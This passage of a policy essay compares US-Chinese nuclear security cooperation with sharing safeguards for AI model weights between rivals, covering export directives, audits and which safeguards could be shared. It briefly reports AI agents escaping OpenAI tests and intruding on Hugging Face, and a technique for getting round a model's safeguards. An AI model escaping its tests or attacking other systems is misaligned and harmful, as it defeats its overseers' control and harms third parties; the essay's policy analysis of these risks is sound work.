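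Attempts to restart the programme failed over the wording of a letter. In late 2003 Linton Brooks, who ran the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, wrote to China that the laboratories were willing to resume. General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of Chinese nuclear weapons research, wanted a letter stating that the earlier work had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks could get his colleagues to agree only that it had been legal.

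Qian had personal reasons for insisting. Hu told Hecker that the Cox Report had damaged both men, and other Chinese scientists said that even their family and friends seemed to believe they had stolen the technology behind China's weapons. A programme on AI would start with similar grievances over the distillation of American models.

### The civilian route

Cooperation continued at civilian sites. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped China better protect radioactive materials near the venues from terrorists, who could have used them in a dirty bomb. Hecker counts upgrades to 11 facilities at eight sites. Pregenzer (2011), in *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations*, gives seven sites and adds that the Chinese government asked for further upgrades and training courses over the next few years.

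The upgrades were the closest China came to accepting the kind of help Russia accepted. American specialists worked on actual security systems at Chinese sites, and China wanted more. But the sites were civilian, the materials were not weapons, and the Olympics gave China a deadline and an unusually strong wish to avoid an incident. Hecker writes that his Chinese colleagues considered nuclear terrorism a foreign problem until several visits and workshops changed their minds.

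In January 2011 the United States and China agreed to set up a permanent Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security in Beijing's Fangshan district. Pregenzer, a scientist at Sandia, describes it as a substantial investment by both countries, with test facilities based largely on Sandia's own. Nextgov confirms that the two governments jointly paid for the construction. The centre opened in March 2016 and trains people from across the Asia-Pacific region to detect intruders, respond to attacks and stop smuggling. A Chinese state body, the State Nuclear Security Technology Center, runs it.

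A donor can therefore spend money in a strong rival's country. But the United States helped pay for a school, and China did not have to show visiting Americans how it guarded its warheads. A shared training centre for AI security staff would be similar. It could use a mock data centre, with no real model in the building, to teach people how to limit outgoing data or vet new employees.

Nobody knows how far the lessons spread in China. Hecker believes that three decades of cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, including military ones, because the weapons academy could learn from its civilian colleagues. But he also admits that the Americans are not sure how much the defence complex adopted, since they lost direct contact with it after 1999. That uncertainty is easier to support than his belief. American donors could count the fences they bought in Russia, but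 a donor who shares only methods may never find out whether anyone uses them.

### Stanford's workshops

Hecker moved to Stanford University in 2005, which freed him from the restrictions on the weapons laboratories. From 2014 to 2020 Stanford ran a technical programme with Chinese nuclear agencies, including the weapons academy's Center for Strategic Studies. American foundations paid for most of it, with an early grant from the Naval Postgraduate School. Most meetings took place at Stanford's centre at Peking University because China had severely restricted its participants' foreign travel after 2013.

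*Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) explains that China could already build whatever security technology it considered essential, so the programme concentrated on defining threats and working out what a security system needed to do. Participants began with smuggled nuclear material, dirty bombs and nuclear forensics, which traces material to its source. In 2016 and 2017 they worked through terrorist scenarios in tabletop exercises, often with younger experts, and then turned to North Korea. The covid pandemic halted the collaboration in early 2020.

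These workshops are a better guide to AI than the laboratory exchanges of the 1990s. China had then carried out about 45 nuclear tests to America's 1,054, and its scientists were eager to learn from the more experienced Americans. Chinese AI companies are only about half a year behind American ones and have capable engineers of their own. They would gain more from working through how a criminal gang might bribe an employee, or how an AI agent might escape from a test, than from a demonstration of door alarms. Both sides could also contribute, which would make the exchange easier to defend as reciprocal.

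### July 2026

Official relations worsened even as the Stanford programme continued. In 2018 the United States heavily restricted civil nuclear exports to China because it feared technology theft and military use. Simon Thorpe, a fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), writes that high-level collaboration on another facility like the Beijing centre would now be exceedingly difficult.

The building has remained useful since official engagement stalled. On 28 and 29 July 2026, experts from both countries met there for a Track II dialogue that has convened several times since 2018. NTI organised it with a Chinese arms control association and the state body that runs the centre. The participants discussed using AI to test defences against more realistic threats and to keep better accounts of nuclear material, especially in transit. They also considered AI-driven cyberattacks on nuclear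 facilities, and agreed that humans should stay involved in every decision AI helps to make at those facilities.

The two delegations of nuclear experts discussed AI in nuclear plants, and guarding AI models was not on the agenda. Both insisted that nuclear facilities should always be off limits to military attack, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which some AI strategists favour, depends on data centres remaining possible targets.

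### What a strong rival accepted

From the 1980s to 2016, China accepted training, workshops, demonstration equipment, security upgrades at civilian sites and a jointly funded school. A nuclear power can therefore accept protective help from a rival without being in collapse. For AI, China's example supports sharing methods and warnings with a rival more than paying for its security.

Lab-to-lab cooperation did not include American money to guard China's warheads, American audits of how China spent that money, or joint custody of anything, so the record does not show whether China would have accepted them. China gave American visitors remarkable access, but it chose what they saw and could stop inviting them, whereas the umbrella agreement required Russia to let American officials inspect how it used the equipment they supplied.

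China's behavior when it felt exposed suggests that it would have resisted. Its test institute turned down even a study of mining vibrations for fear of revealing old secrets, and after 1999 its weapons scientists mostly stayed out while civilian institutes worked with the Americans. China could also turn to Russia. Hecker finds signs in Russian publications that China's weapons academy has worked with Russian weapons laboratories since the early 1990s, mostly on the science behind nuclear weapons, which the Americans would not share. A donor that offers only help with security, with conditions, may be replaced by a partner that offers what the recipient wants.

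## Private companies as owners of the dangerous asset

The Chinese institutes that worked with American laboratories belonged to the state, as did the Russian sites that CTR upgraded. The Russian government could therefore deliver what it promised when it signed the umbrella agreement in 1992. It could let American contractors into a missile base, protect them from lawsuits and order the commander to install their fences. Moscow often delayed or refused, but once it agreed to open a storage site, there was no private owner to object.

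An American president could not make the same promise about an AI company. Suppose Washington agreed to let Chinese auditors see how OpenAI guards its weights. OpenAI owns the weights, but a cloud company may own the servers that hold them and a landlord may own the building. Any of them could refuse entry. If an auditor's equipment ruined an expensive training run, the US government could waive its own claims, but the companies would normally keep theirs. Washington would need the owners' consent or a law that overrode their rights.

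Beijing has more ways to pressure companies, but it doesn't own the leading Chinese models either. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the planned official talks between the two countries, calls AI the first technology of such importance that governments neither developed nor incubated. It also describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, where the officials who know how to test advanced models are mostly not the ones who can give orders.

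### What each government can require

The US federal government mostly asks AI companies to cooperate rather than requiring it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has voluntary agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI, but it cannot stop a release. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that added classified tests of what the most advanced models can do in a cyberattack. The order encourages developers to give the government access up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

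Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the order as a more custodial approach from an administration that had at first left companies relatively free to act as they chose. But the framework for the tests is confidential. In September, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

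Chinese developers face more requirements. The Cyberspace Administration of China clears generative AI services through a filing system and requires security assessments from developers of large foundation models. The Ministry of Public Security regulates the security of company networks.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Before public release | Voluntary federal testing | Compulsory filing and security assessment |
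| Security of company networks | No general federal rule for AI laboratories | Ministry of Public Security rules for all companies |
| Sending models abroad | Commerce Department can require a licence by letter | Draft licensing rules for large models |
| Official body for testing the most advanced models | CAISI, without power over releases | None with clear authority |

China's formal powers appear stronger, but its system for approving public services is poorly suited to an unreleased model on a laboratory's own servers. Chinese companies also resist disclosure. Asia Society reports that the National Data Administration met resistance when it tried to inventory the data that companies hold. Companies would presumably be even less willing to list their models and security weaknesses.

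### The power to forbid

Washington does have one strong power over private developers, which it used ten days after the executive order. On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to switch off both models for every customer to comply. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the technique had turned up only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

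The department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction on 26 June. Four days later it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The directive's legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also told companies for years that using software remotely did not count as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded the government's authority.

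A single letter took two models off the market worldwide, but it could not have forced Anthropic to improve its security or admit an inspector. Russia's government could order both at its own sites.

### What an American company may teach a Chinese one

Export law also limits the help that American companies could offer. It covers "technology", which Mayer Brown describes as information required to develop, produce or use a product or software. Instructions for making an advanced chip are one example. Advice on vetting new employees or limiting outgoing data is probably not controlled in itself, and companies can generally publish a security manual without a licence.

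A private course for Chinese engineers would be riskier. Holding it in the United States would not help, because giving controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as an export to that person's country. The engineers' employer matters too. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the Chinese institutions that can test advanced models, has been on the American trade blacklist since 2025, so even fairly ordinary technical help could need a licence. The Commerce Department can also write to a company to require a licence for any item under its rules if it sees an unacceptable risk that Chinese military intelligence will get the item.

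The June directive raised a further difficulty by treating remote access to a model as an export. By that reasoning, an American company that let a Chinese laboratory use its model to search for flaws in the laboratory's own network would be exporting the model. Commerce withdrew the directive without settling whether the reasoning was sound. A cautious company would ask for permission before teaching the laboratory anything, and the US government would then have to decide whether to approve help for a Chinese competitor.

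### Paying hospitals to give up caesium

Governments have sometimes secured dangerous material that was privately owned. American hospitals, blood banks and universities own machines that use radioactive caesium-137 to treat blood before transfusions. A thief could use the caesium in a dirty bomb (American Nuclear Society, *Last of Cs-137 irradiators removed from South Carolina*, 2026).

In 2014 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after American nuclear weapons, began offering to replace cesium irradiators with X-ray devices. NNSA's *Cesium Irradiator Replacement Project* sets out the terms. Participation is voluntary. The government removes and disposes of the old machine for free, which saves the owner at least $500,000. It also pays up to half the price of the X-ray device, but only after the old machine is gone and the new one is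 in place. It sometimes covers training, maintenance or building work as well.

The sums are large for a hospital or a university department but small for the government. At the University of Connecticut's Storrs campus, the programme offset about $882,000 of the cost to remove and replace one 1969 machine, according to UConn Today's *Irradiator Removal Saves Millions of Dollars While Making Campuses Safer*. NNSA removed 68 radioactive devices of various kinds across the country in 2025, and if each removal was worth $500,000, the total was $34 million.

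Progress was slow at first. By March 2019 the programme had replaced 50 blood irradiators and had commitments for 79 more, according to Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *In the News*. By July 2025 NNSA said it had removed or had under contract 91 per cent of American caesium blood irradiators. NNSA's *Making America safer* (2026), published in February, gave the figure as 94 per cent. The share is a little over 75 per cent when research machines are included. Congress wants the last blood irradiators gone by the end of 2027, but U.S. Code's *Title 10, §6156* assigns that goal to NNSA's administrator, and hospitals can still refuse to take part.

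Owners had good reasons to give up their caesium. An X-ray device does the same job, and a hospital that switches no longer risks liability for an accident or theft and faces lighter security licensing requirements. The programme is voluntary, but compulsory rules make caesium burdensome to keep.

An AI company has no equivalent of the X-ray device, because the dangerous model is often also the product. A government could pay for better security around the model and, like NNSA, pay only when the work is finished. But half a million dollars would hardly influence a company with billions in revenue. Quicker export approvals or protection from some lawsuits might be worth more to it. Each refusal would also matter more. If only ten companies in the world train leading models and one refuses, that company becomes an obvious target for thieves.

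The irradiator programme therefore weakens the objection that governments cannot secure what they don't own, at least within one country. It is less informative about rival states, because NNSA plans removals with the owner, state regulators and local police, who all work under American law. A blood bank that accepts free removal reveals nothing a foreign competitor would want, and no foreign official has to see its security arrangements.

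### The accord, the evaluators and Illinois

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers for AI. It asks companies for four layers of checks, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- Controls that monitor what models can do during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems.
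- An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- A committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and leaves the companies to develop standards at regular meetings. Its controls deal mainly with what a model might do, such as the escape that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, and much less with theft of the model. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the event but did not sign, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports. Both companies run data centres that other developers use, so their absence from the accord matters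 for the security of model weights.

Two developers had already gone somewhat further. On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded" evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator who is there every day could notice a propped-open door that an annual auditor would miss, though the company would also have to vet that evaluator.

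Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making the state the first to require independent safety audits of leading AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations in which the industry had a large influence.

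The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. China's draft export rules use the same computing threshold. From 1 January 2028, each company covered by the Illinois act's main duties must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how it protects unreleased weights from theft by insiders or outsiders. An auditor with no financial interest in the company must check every year that it follows the plan.

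The auditor checks whether the company has kept its own promises, so a company that promises little can pass. A developer has to report a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, and then within 72 hours. The state might therefore first hear of a theft months later, after someone had died. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company that meets the revenue test.

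### The domestic half of an international arrangement

Even so, laws of this kind could solve much of the ownership problem. Belfield proposes that governments first regulate their own developers, and that an international agency then make the national rules consistent and monitor them. Each government would make demands only of companies it has power over, and would be accountable to the other for the results.

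Most American chemical plants are private, which made the Chemical Weapons Convention harder to carry out in the United States. After the country joined, Congress dealt with this by passing a law in 1998 that lets officials seek a warrant when an owner refuses to admit international inspectors. Congress could pass a similar law for AI companies.

Illinois could not represent the American side of an agreement by itself, because US states cannot make treaties. It would accept federal rules in place of its own if they included equivalent audits. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license the auditing organisations that large developers hire, and a Virginia law that orders a study of the same idea. If licensed auditors worked to a common standard, such as RAND's security levels, Washington could report their findings to Beijing, which would learn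 very little from a certificate that a company had kept its own promises.

China would have to produce something comparable to the American audit reports. No Chinese law gives American officials similar information about Alibaba or DeepSeek. Chinese officials will be able to read the American reports without any agreement, because Illinois requires companies to post redacted copies online. But companies may redact anything that would endanger their cybersecurity or American national security, which would remove much of what a rival most wanted to know.

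Stronger security could make inspection harder to arrange. Belfield expects companies to need help from their own countries' intelligence agencies to withstand the most capable foreign hackers. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, makes the same argument, mainly because of the threat of Chinese theft, and recommends classified briefings for companies and a lead federal agency for their security. If American agencies help design a laboratory's defences against China, the laboratory will contain government secrets as well as commercial ones, and Washington will be even less willing to let a Chinese inspector in.

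### A bankrupt AI company

The nearest private counterpart to a failing state is a failing company. Suppose an American start-up trains a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, does not release it, and runs out of money in 2028. The model's weights are on rented servers, the engineers have not been paid for a month, and the creditors want to sell whatever they can. Several authorities could step in, but none is responsible for all of these problems.

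| Who could act | Power | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy court | Approve or refuse a sale, and attach conditions | Has no security staff, and creditors want the highest price |
| Commerce Department | Forbid a transfer to foreigners by letter | Does not cover American buyers or pay for guards |
| Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States | Review a foreign takeover, which the President can then block | May not cover the sale of a bare copy of the weights |
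| Illinois | Enforce audits and security plans | Main duties apply only above $500 million in revenue |
| A federal agency | Buy the weights and guard them | Needs money and a willing seller |

The Commerce Department could act fastest. It enforces no standing control on exporting weights, so it would need to send a letter like the one Anthropic received. That would keep an honest seller from dealing with a foreign buyer. An American buyer with poor security could still bid, and Illinois might have no authority over it. The Act's definition of a developer covers whoever trains a model, so it may not cover a company that only buys and runs one.

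Buying the weights would be closest to what the United States did in Kazakhstan. A bankrupt company's model may sell for a fraction of what it cost to train. But the agency would have to move quickly and find any other copies, including those in the cloud company's backup systems or on engineers' drives.

The weeks before the sale would be the most dangerous. The people who guard the weights may leave when their pay stops, and whoever runs the bankrupt company has a duty to creditors that makes new spending on security hard to justify. Regulators could require developers to set aside money for guarding their models after a collapse, much as American nuclear plant operators have to save for dismantling their reactors.

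The engineers are harder to retain than the weights because a court cannot transfer them to a chosen buyer. Most would probably find work at other American companies within weeks, so a science centre like the one in Moscow would have little to do. The government would more urgently need to cancel their passwords before they left.

A Chinese developer in the same position would face a more powerful government. Asia Society sees the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, gaining influence when AI companies restructure overseas. Beijing could probably steer the assets to a buyer it trusted.

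Neither government would let the other take custody of a dangerous model or pay for its guards, because the rival would be one of the most likely bidders for it. The governments could tell each other when such a model had been sold to a secure owner, which would ease fears that a gang had bought it. They should wait until the sale is complete, because telling the rival earlier would reveal to its spies where to find a poorly guarded model.

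## Sharing protective methods without exposing secrets

If the United States only advised China on how to guard AI models, no foreign engineer would have to enter a private company's building, and most of the ownership problems would disappear. But explaining a safeguard can reveal much about what it protects. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) examines how American nuclear engineers dealt with this problem for decades.

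Ding argues that willingness to help a rival is not enough. Officials can explain a simple safeguard in a speech, but a complex one depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together and can't fully write down. It may also be built so deeply into a weapon that a full explanation would give away the weapon's design. Engineers can still help, but only through a long series of careful conversations with people they trust.

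Lev Ryabev, Russia's deputy minister of atomic energy, described the problem of tacit knowledge in December 1995, when an American official asked him what worried him most about maintaining Russian warheads without nuclear tests. "People," he answered, according to the recollections in Hecker (2023), *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement*. Warheads would change in subtle ways over time, and Ryabev thought people who had never designed or tested one would not recognise which changes were risky.

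Ding used archives and 20 interviews to compare four cases in which the United States considered sharing nuclear safeguards.

| Case | Safeguard | Had the engineers worked together? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Early coded locks | No | Shared |
| China, 1990–99 | Coded locks | Hardly | Not shared |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Advanced coded locks | Hardly | Basic aid only |
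| Russia, 1994–2007 | Monitoring and access control | Yes | Shared |

### Simple locks and advanced ones

Between 1961 and 1963, American officials used speeches and meetings to explain the concept of permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, to the Soviet Union. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that the early locks were simple enough to describe without compromising weapons secrets. Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, said that a 12-year-old who had the concept could understand the mechanics within minutes. Soviet engineers could then build their own locks, so they didn't have to trust American ones.

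Advanced locks are harder to share than fences because they are part of the warhead. After the September 11 attacks, the United States gave Pakistan about $100 million in basic nuclear security aid but did not transfer its advanced locks. One obstacle was the fear that an American lock would contain a hidden kill switch that Washington could use to disable Pakistan's weapons. Pakistani engineers could have ruled that out only by understanding the lock about as well as its designers did. Sharing the lock would therefore have required the Americans to explain a great deal about their own technology and the Pakistanis to explain the weapon it was meant to fit.

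### The warhead exchange with Russia

Former enemies shared complex methods through the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, in which American and Russian weapons engineers discussed how to store, monitor and dismantle warheads safely. Ding dates the exchange from 1994 to 2007, while the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons* dates its work from 1995 to 2005.

The engineers had begun learning how to talk to each other in 1988, when the two countries carried out joint experiments at their nuclear test sites to measure the power of explosions. Evgeny Avrorin, a Russian weapons scientist, recalls that his side worried the measuring cables might also pick up sensitive electromagnetic signals. At first the Russians could hardly explain this concern without revealing what they wanted to hide. The two sides eventually agreed to filter out the high-frequency part of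 the signal, which the measurement did not need.

In December 1992 Russian specialists visiting Los Alamos asked to talk privately about problems in dismantling warheads. While the American laboratories waited for a reply from Washington, Sandia National Laboratories used $1 million of its own budget to start smaller contacts, and the State Department approved joint seminars. Six Americans and about 30 Russians met in Yekaterinburg in July 1993 and agreed that they needed a shared glossary. By the end of September they had 40 projects under way, worth $500,000 in total.

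The laboratories then exchanged "sensitive but unclassified" practices at four symposia, according to CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*. Rodion Voznyuk, who had analysed nuclear arsenals at one of the Russian weapons centres, thought the meetings helped because Russian security officers saw that scientists could talk without breaking the rules. When the governments began formal negotiations in February 1994, they needed only three short rounds to agree on a text.

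The U.S. and Russian governments' *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (1994) aimed to make the handling of warheads safer "through the exchange of accumulated experience", according to its preamble. The 1992 umbrella agreement had referred only to assisting Russia. Ryabev thought the change was important because he expected suspicion if only one side benefited.

The engineers shared much of this experience indirectly. When Russians described an approach they were considering, the Americans could tell them that it would fail, without revealing what American engineers had done instead. The Americans used this method to help with an automated Russian system that tracked the location and condition of warheads at several sites. The method depends on tacit knowledge on both sides. Listeners need experience to learn much from being told that an idea is wrong, and an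 adviser without it might reveal too much in explaining why.

The exchange also produced an "information barrier", a device that measured a closed container of plutonium and displayed only yes or no. Specialists at Los Alamos demonstrated it in 2000. It could confirm, for instance, that the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as it is in weapons-grade material, without showing the exact ratio, which Russia wanted to keep secret.

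The two sides have to fix the questions beforehand, because an inspector who could keep changing the threshold would soon find the hidden number. Each answer can halve the range in which it lies, so after n questions the remaining range is

r = R / 2ⁿ

where R is the range at the start. If the ratio lies between 0 and 0.1, ten questions are enough to locate it within about 0.0001. Neither government ever used the device to verify an agreement, though participants considered it workable.

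Even engineers who trusted each other faced limits on what they could share. Viktor Mikhailov, the Russian atomic energy minister, let a senior weapons designer lecture at Sandia on condition that he explain only broad approaches. The Russians believed that the United States had promised them fast computers, but the State and Commerce Departments would not allow the transfer, and the Russians resented the refusal for years. Fast computers would have helped Russia maintain its warheads, but they could also have helped it design new ones.

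### Other explanations for the four cases

Ding's theory fits the broad pattern. A simple idea reached the Soviet Union even though the two sides' engineers were strangers, but the Americans shared complex methods only with Russian engineers they had known for years. RAND gives more weight to relationships and credits earlier contact between experts even in the Soviet case.

But Russia differed from Pakistan and China not only in trust but also in its laboratories' need for money. Yuri Barmakov, who directed one of them, admits that curiosity and "materialistic interest" drew his institute in, and says that even modest contracts helped a great deal. Voznyuk disagrees that money was the main reason. Both men are describing their own motives long afterwards, but Barmakov's account is a little easier to believe because it is less flattering.

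The failures have other explanations too. Washington feared that better locks would make Pakistan bolder, and the Energy Department cited the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when it refused China. Chinese scientists also asked for older types of lock in the early 1990s, and the United States still refused. Ding's theory suggests that it could have shared those locks if they were simple enough to explain safely. Politics can prevent a country from sharing a safeguard even when sharing it would be technically easy.

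With only four cases, nobody can separate the effect of trust from the effects of money, law and fear. Trust is also partly a result of cooperation. The Americans and Russians who first met around 1988 had been in contact for six years when they got a formal agreement. The James Martin Center's account of how much personal trust mattered comes largely from people who had made the programme work, and participants in a failed exchange might remember other causes.

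The cases better support the narrower claim that when a safeguard is part of a secret design, someone who knows that design has to judge what each answer would reveal. The cable filter, the indirect advice and the information barrier each solved that problem, and all of them required engineers from both sides to work out what the other side needed to know. This would be true whether money or friendship had brought them together.

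### A permissive action link for AI

Ding also considers what his findings mean for a "permissive action link for AI", a lock that would stop people from using a powerful model without authorisation. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. The lock is a good example, since the idea of preventing unauthorised use transfers to AI better than the nuclear device does.

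One version would keep a model's weights encrypted in storage. Chips would decrypt them only after two authorised people had supplied separate keys, so a thief who copied the encrypted file could not run the model. Bucknall and colleagues mention proposals to protect models with hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that store keys and carry out encryption.

A nuclear lock stays in the weapon, so whoever steals the weapon also has to defeat the lock. Encryption lacks this advantage because an AI model has to be decrypted before it can run. If a thief gets the decrypted weights, every copy made from them will be unlocked.

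The lock would also not prevent a model from misbehaving after an authorised person has switched it on. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already running inside OpenAI's own tests, so requiring a code at start-up would not have stopped them.

An American company could explain the two-key idea to a Chinese laboratory in a few minutes, much as American officials explained the early nuclear locks. But to install a working lock, its engineers would have to adapt it to the laboratory's chips and the software that runs its model, and they would learn about both in the process. China would also have the same reason as Pakistan to fear a kill switch, and it has already questioned Nvidia about back doors in its chips. The Chinese laboratory would do better to build the lock itself from the idea.

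### Which safeguards rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in working with a rival on AI safety:

- The research might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere.
- It might help the rival's AI more than the donor's.
- It might expose other national secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid.
- The rival might use the work to cause harm, for instance by planting a back door.

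The researchers assessed these risks in four areas of research. They judged cooperation on written protocols and methods for verifying claims about AI systems to be less challenging than cooperation on shared infrastructure or evaluations. RAND is more cautious and would rather limit cooperation to non-technical subjects.

The six safeguards in this table don't match those four areas exactly. The ratings are judgements based on the risks that Bucknall and colleagues describe and on RAND's examples of dual-use research.

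| Safeguard | Tie to the model | Help to a rival's AI | Main secret at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published security standards | Weak | Very little | None, once public |
| Personnel vetting | Weak | Very little | How to pass the checks |
| Incident reporting | Varies | Usually little | Flaws that nobody has fixed |
| Secure hardware | Moderate | Some | Chip designs |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | Strong | Potentially large | Weapons knowledge and ways to improve results |
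| Interpretability | Strong | Uncertain | Ideas for better models |

**Security standards** are the easiest to share. A standard can require two people to approve any access to the weights without describing how a particular laboratory enforces this. Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint work on common standards for protecting weights, including ways for outsiders to check a laboratory's security without seeing the weights. Their precedent is cryptography, where countries have agreed on international standards and kept their own secure versions.

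If the two governments agreed to limit outgoing data from laboratories' most sensitive systems to 10 megabits per second, an information barrier could confirm that a laboratory met the limit without revealing its network plan or actual speed. But an inspector would have to trust that the barrier covered every connection, which would be harder to establish than the contents of one sealed container.

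Sharing personnel vetting methods would not make a rival's AI more capable, because they have almost nothing to do with how a model works, but it could help the rival place a spy. If a Chinese intelligence officer knew which debts, contacts and foreign trips made an American laboratory reject applicants, he could choose a recruit who would pass. Laboratories could safely exchange general advice, such as repeating checks after hiring and watching for sudden debt, but should keep their exact warning signs private.

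Incident reporting is RAND's best example of something the United States could learn from China. All three Chinese AI regulations in force by January 2025 required some form of it, while American policymakers were still discussing how such a system should work. The United States would therefore also benefit from an exchange, even though it is the more advanced country.

Bucknall and colleagues propose starting with a common definition of an AI incident and rules about who should receive which details. Existing public databases rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies keep quiet. Some reports would also help a rival attack. If a laboratory explained exactly how its agents had escaped from a test, other laboratories could fix the same flaw, but an intelligence service could exploit it at any laboratory that hadn't. The laboratory could send a general warning at once and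 the technical details after it had fixed the flaw, but until then other laboratories with the same flaw would have little help finding it.

**Secure hardware** is closer to the advanced nuclear lock. Developing it can require detailed knowledge of existing chips, which companies and governments may not want to disclose. Bucknall and colleagues note that some proposed verification devices would work regardless of chip type, which reduces this problem. They also warn that a rival could insert a back door during joint development and later use it to fake compliance. They suggest publishing the design and paying outsiders to find flaws in it. Publishing the design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, so each country would probably want to make its own chips.

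**Evaluations of dangerous capabilities** test whether a model can, for example, help someone carry out a cyberattack. Sharing them is risky because they also give developers a score to improve. RAND points out that engineers could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. The best testers also know how to get a model to perform at its limit. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which began as a trick for getting better answers and became part of how some models work.

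The questions used to test for biological or nuclear dangers may also contain restricted knowledge. Rivals could more safely share tests for false or biased statements, but those would do little to show whether a stolen model could help a terrorist. They could also share the software that runs tests while keeping the dangerous questions to themselves. One example is Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's testing software, which safety institutes from several countries have already used in a joint exercise.

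Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, might one day help developers show that a model is safe for a particular use. RAND warns that in a few cases, discoveries in the field have led to more efficient model designs. Those designs were no safer, but they needed less computing power, which is especially valuable to Chinese developers cut off from the best chips. Researchers may not know which findings will help build better models until someone has used them that way.

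RAND makes a similar point about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The same technique can make a model refuse dangerous requests or repeat Communist Party ideology. Many developers also see it as a way to improve their products. Interpretability and training methods have little to do with preventing theft, so a programme limited to guarding weights could leave both out and avoid much of the risk of helping a rival's research.

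### Publishing the methods instead

Ding's theory is based on nuclear warheads, but AI safeguards are largely software. A developer can publish the complete code, which thousands of engineers can then read, test and improve without meeting its author. Chinese AI companies have plenty of people who can do this. On this view, AI security needs much less personal trust than warhead security did in the 1990s, when engineers had to discuss things they could not publish.

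Encryption supports the objection. In the late 1990s the US government held an open competition for a new encryption standard, and it chose a design by two Belgian cryptographers after experts from many countries had tried to break the candidates. The standard, AES, now protects ordinary financial transactions around the world, including between people whose governments distrust each other. Publishing the method did not weaken it, because its security depends on keeping the key secret, not the method.

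Some protections for model weights still work when a thief knows about them. If outgoing data is limited, the thief still has to wait for the weights to transfer, and if two people must approve access, the thief still has to corrupt both. Laboratories can publish these methods without losing much protection. Hidden alarms and vetting criteria are riskier to publish because they work partly by surprise. Someone deciding what to publish could start by asking whether a safeguard would still work if the attacker had read about it.

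Publication also reduces the fear of back doors but doesn't remove it. American intelligence is widely believed to have promoted a deliberately weakened random-number generator that became part of international standards in the 2000s. Cryptographers noticed the weakness early, but the generator stayed in use for years. Bucknall and colleagues add that governments and companies often use standard-setting to favour their own interests. A Chinese laboratory would have good reason to examine an American security standard before adopting it, and open publication would at least make that possible.

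The objection is weaker when it comes to putting the methods into practice. A manual can't correct the careless habits that Sagan found in armed forces. A laboratory that reads a published standard may install every recommended control and still configure one wrongly. To get help, it would have to show a foreign expert its network, including the parts that don't work, just as Pakistan would have had to reveal its weapons to get the advanced locks.

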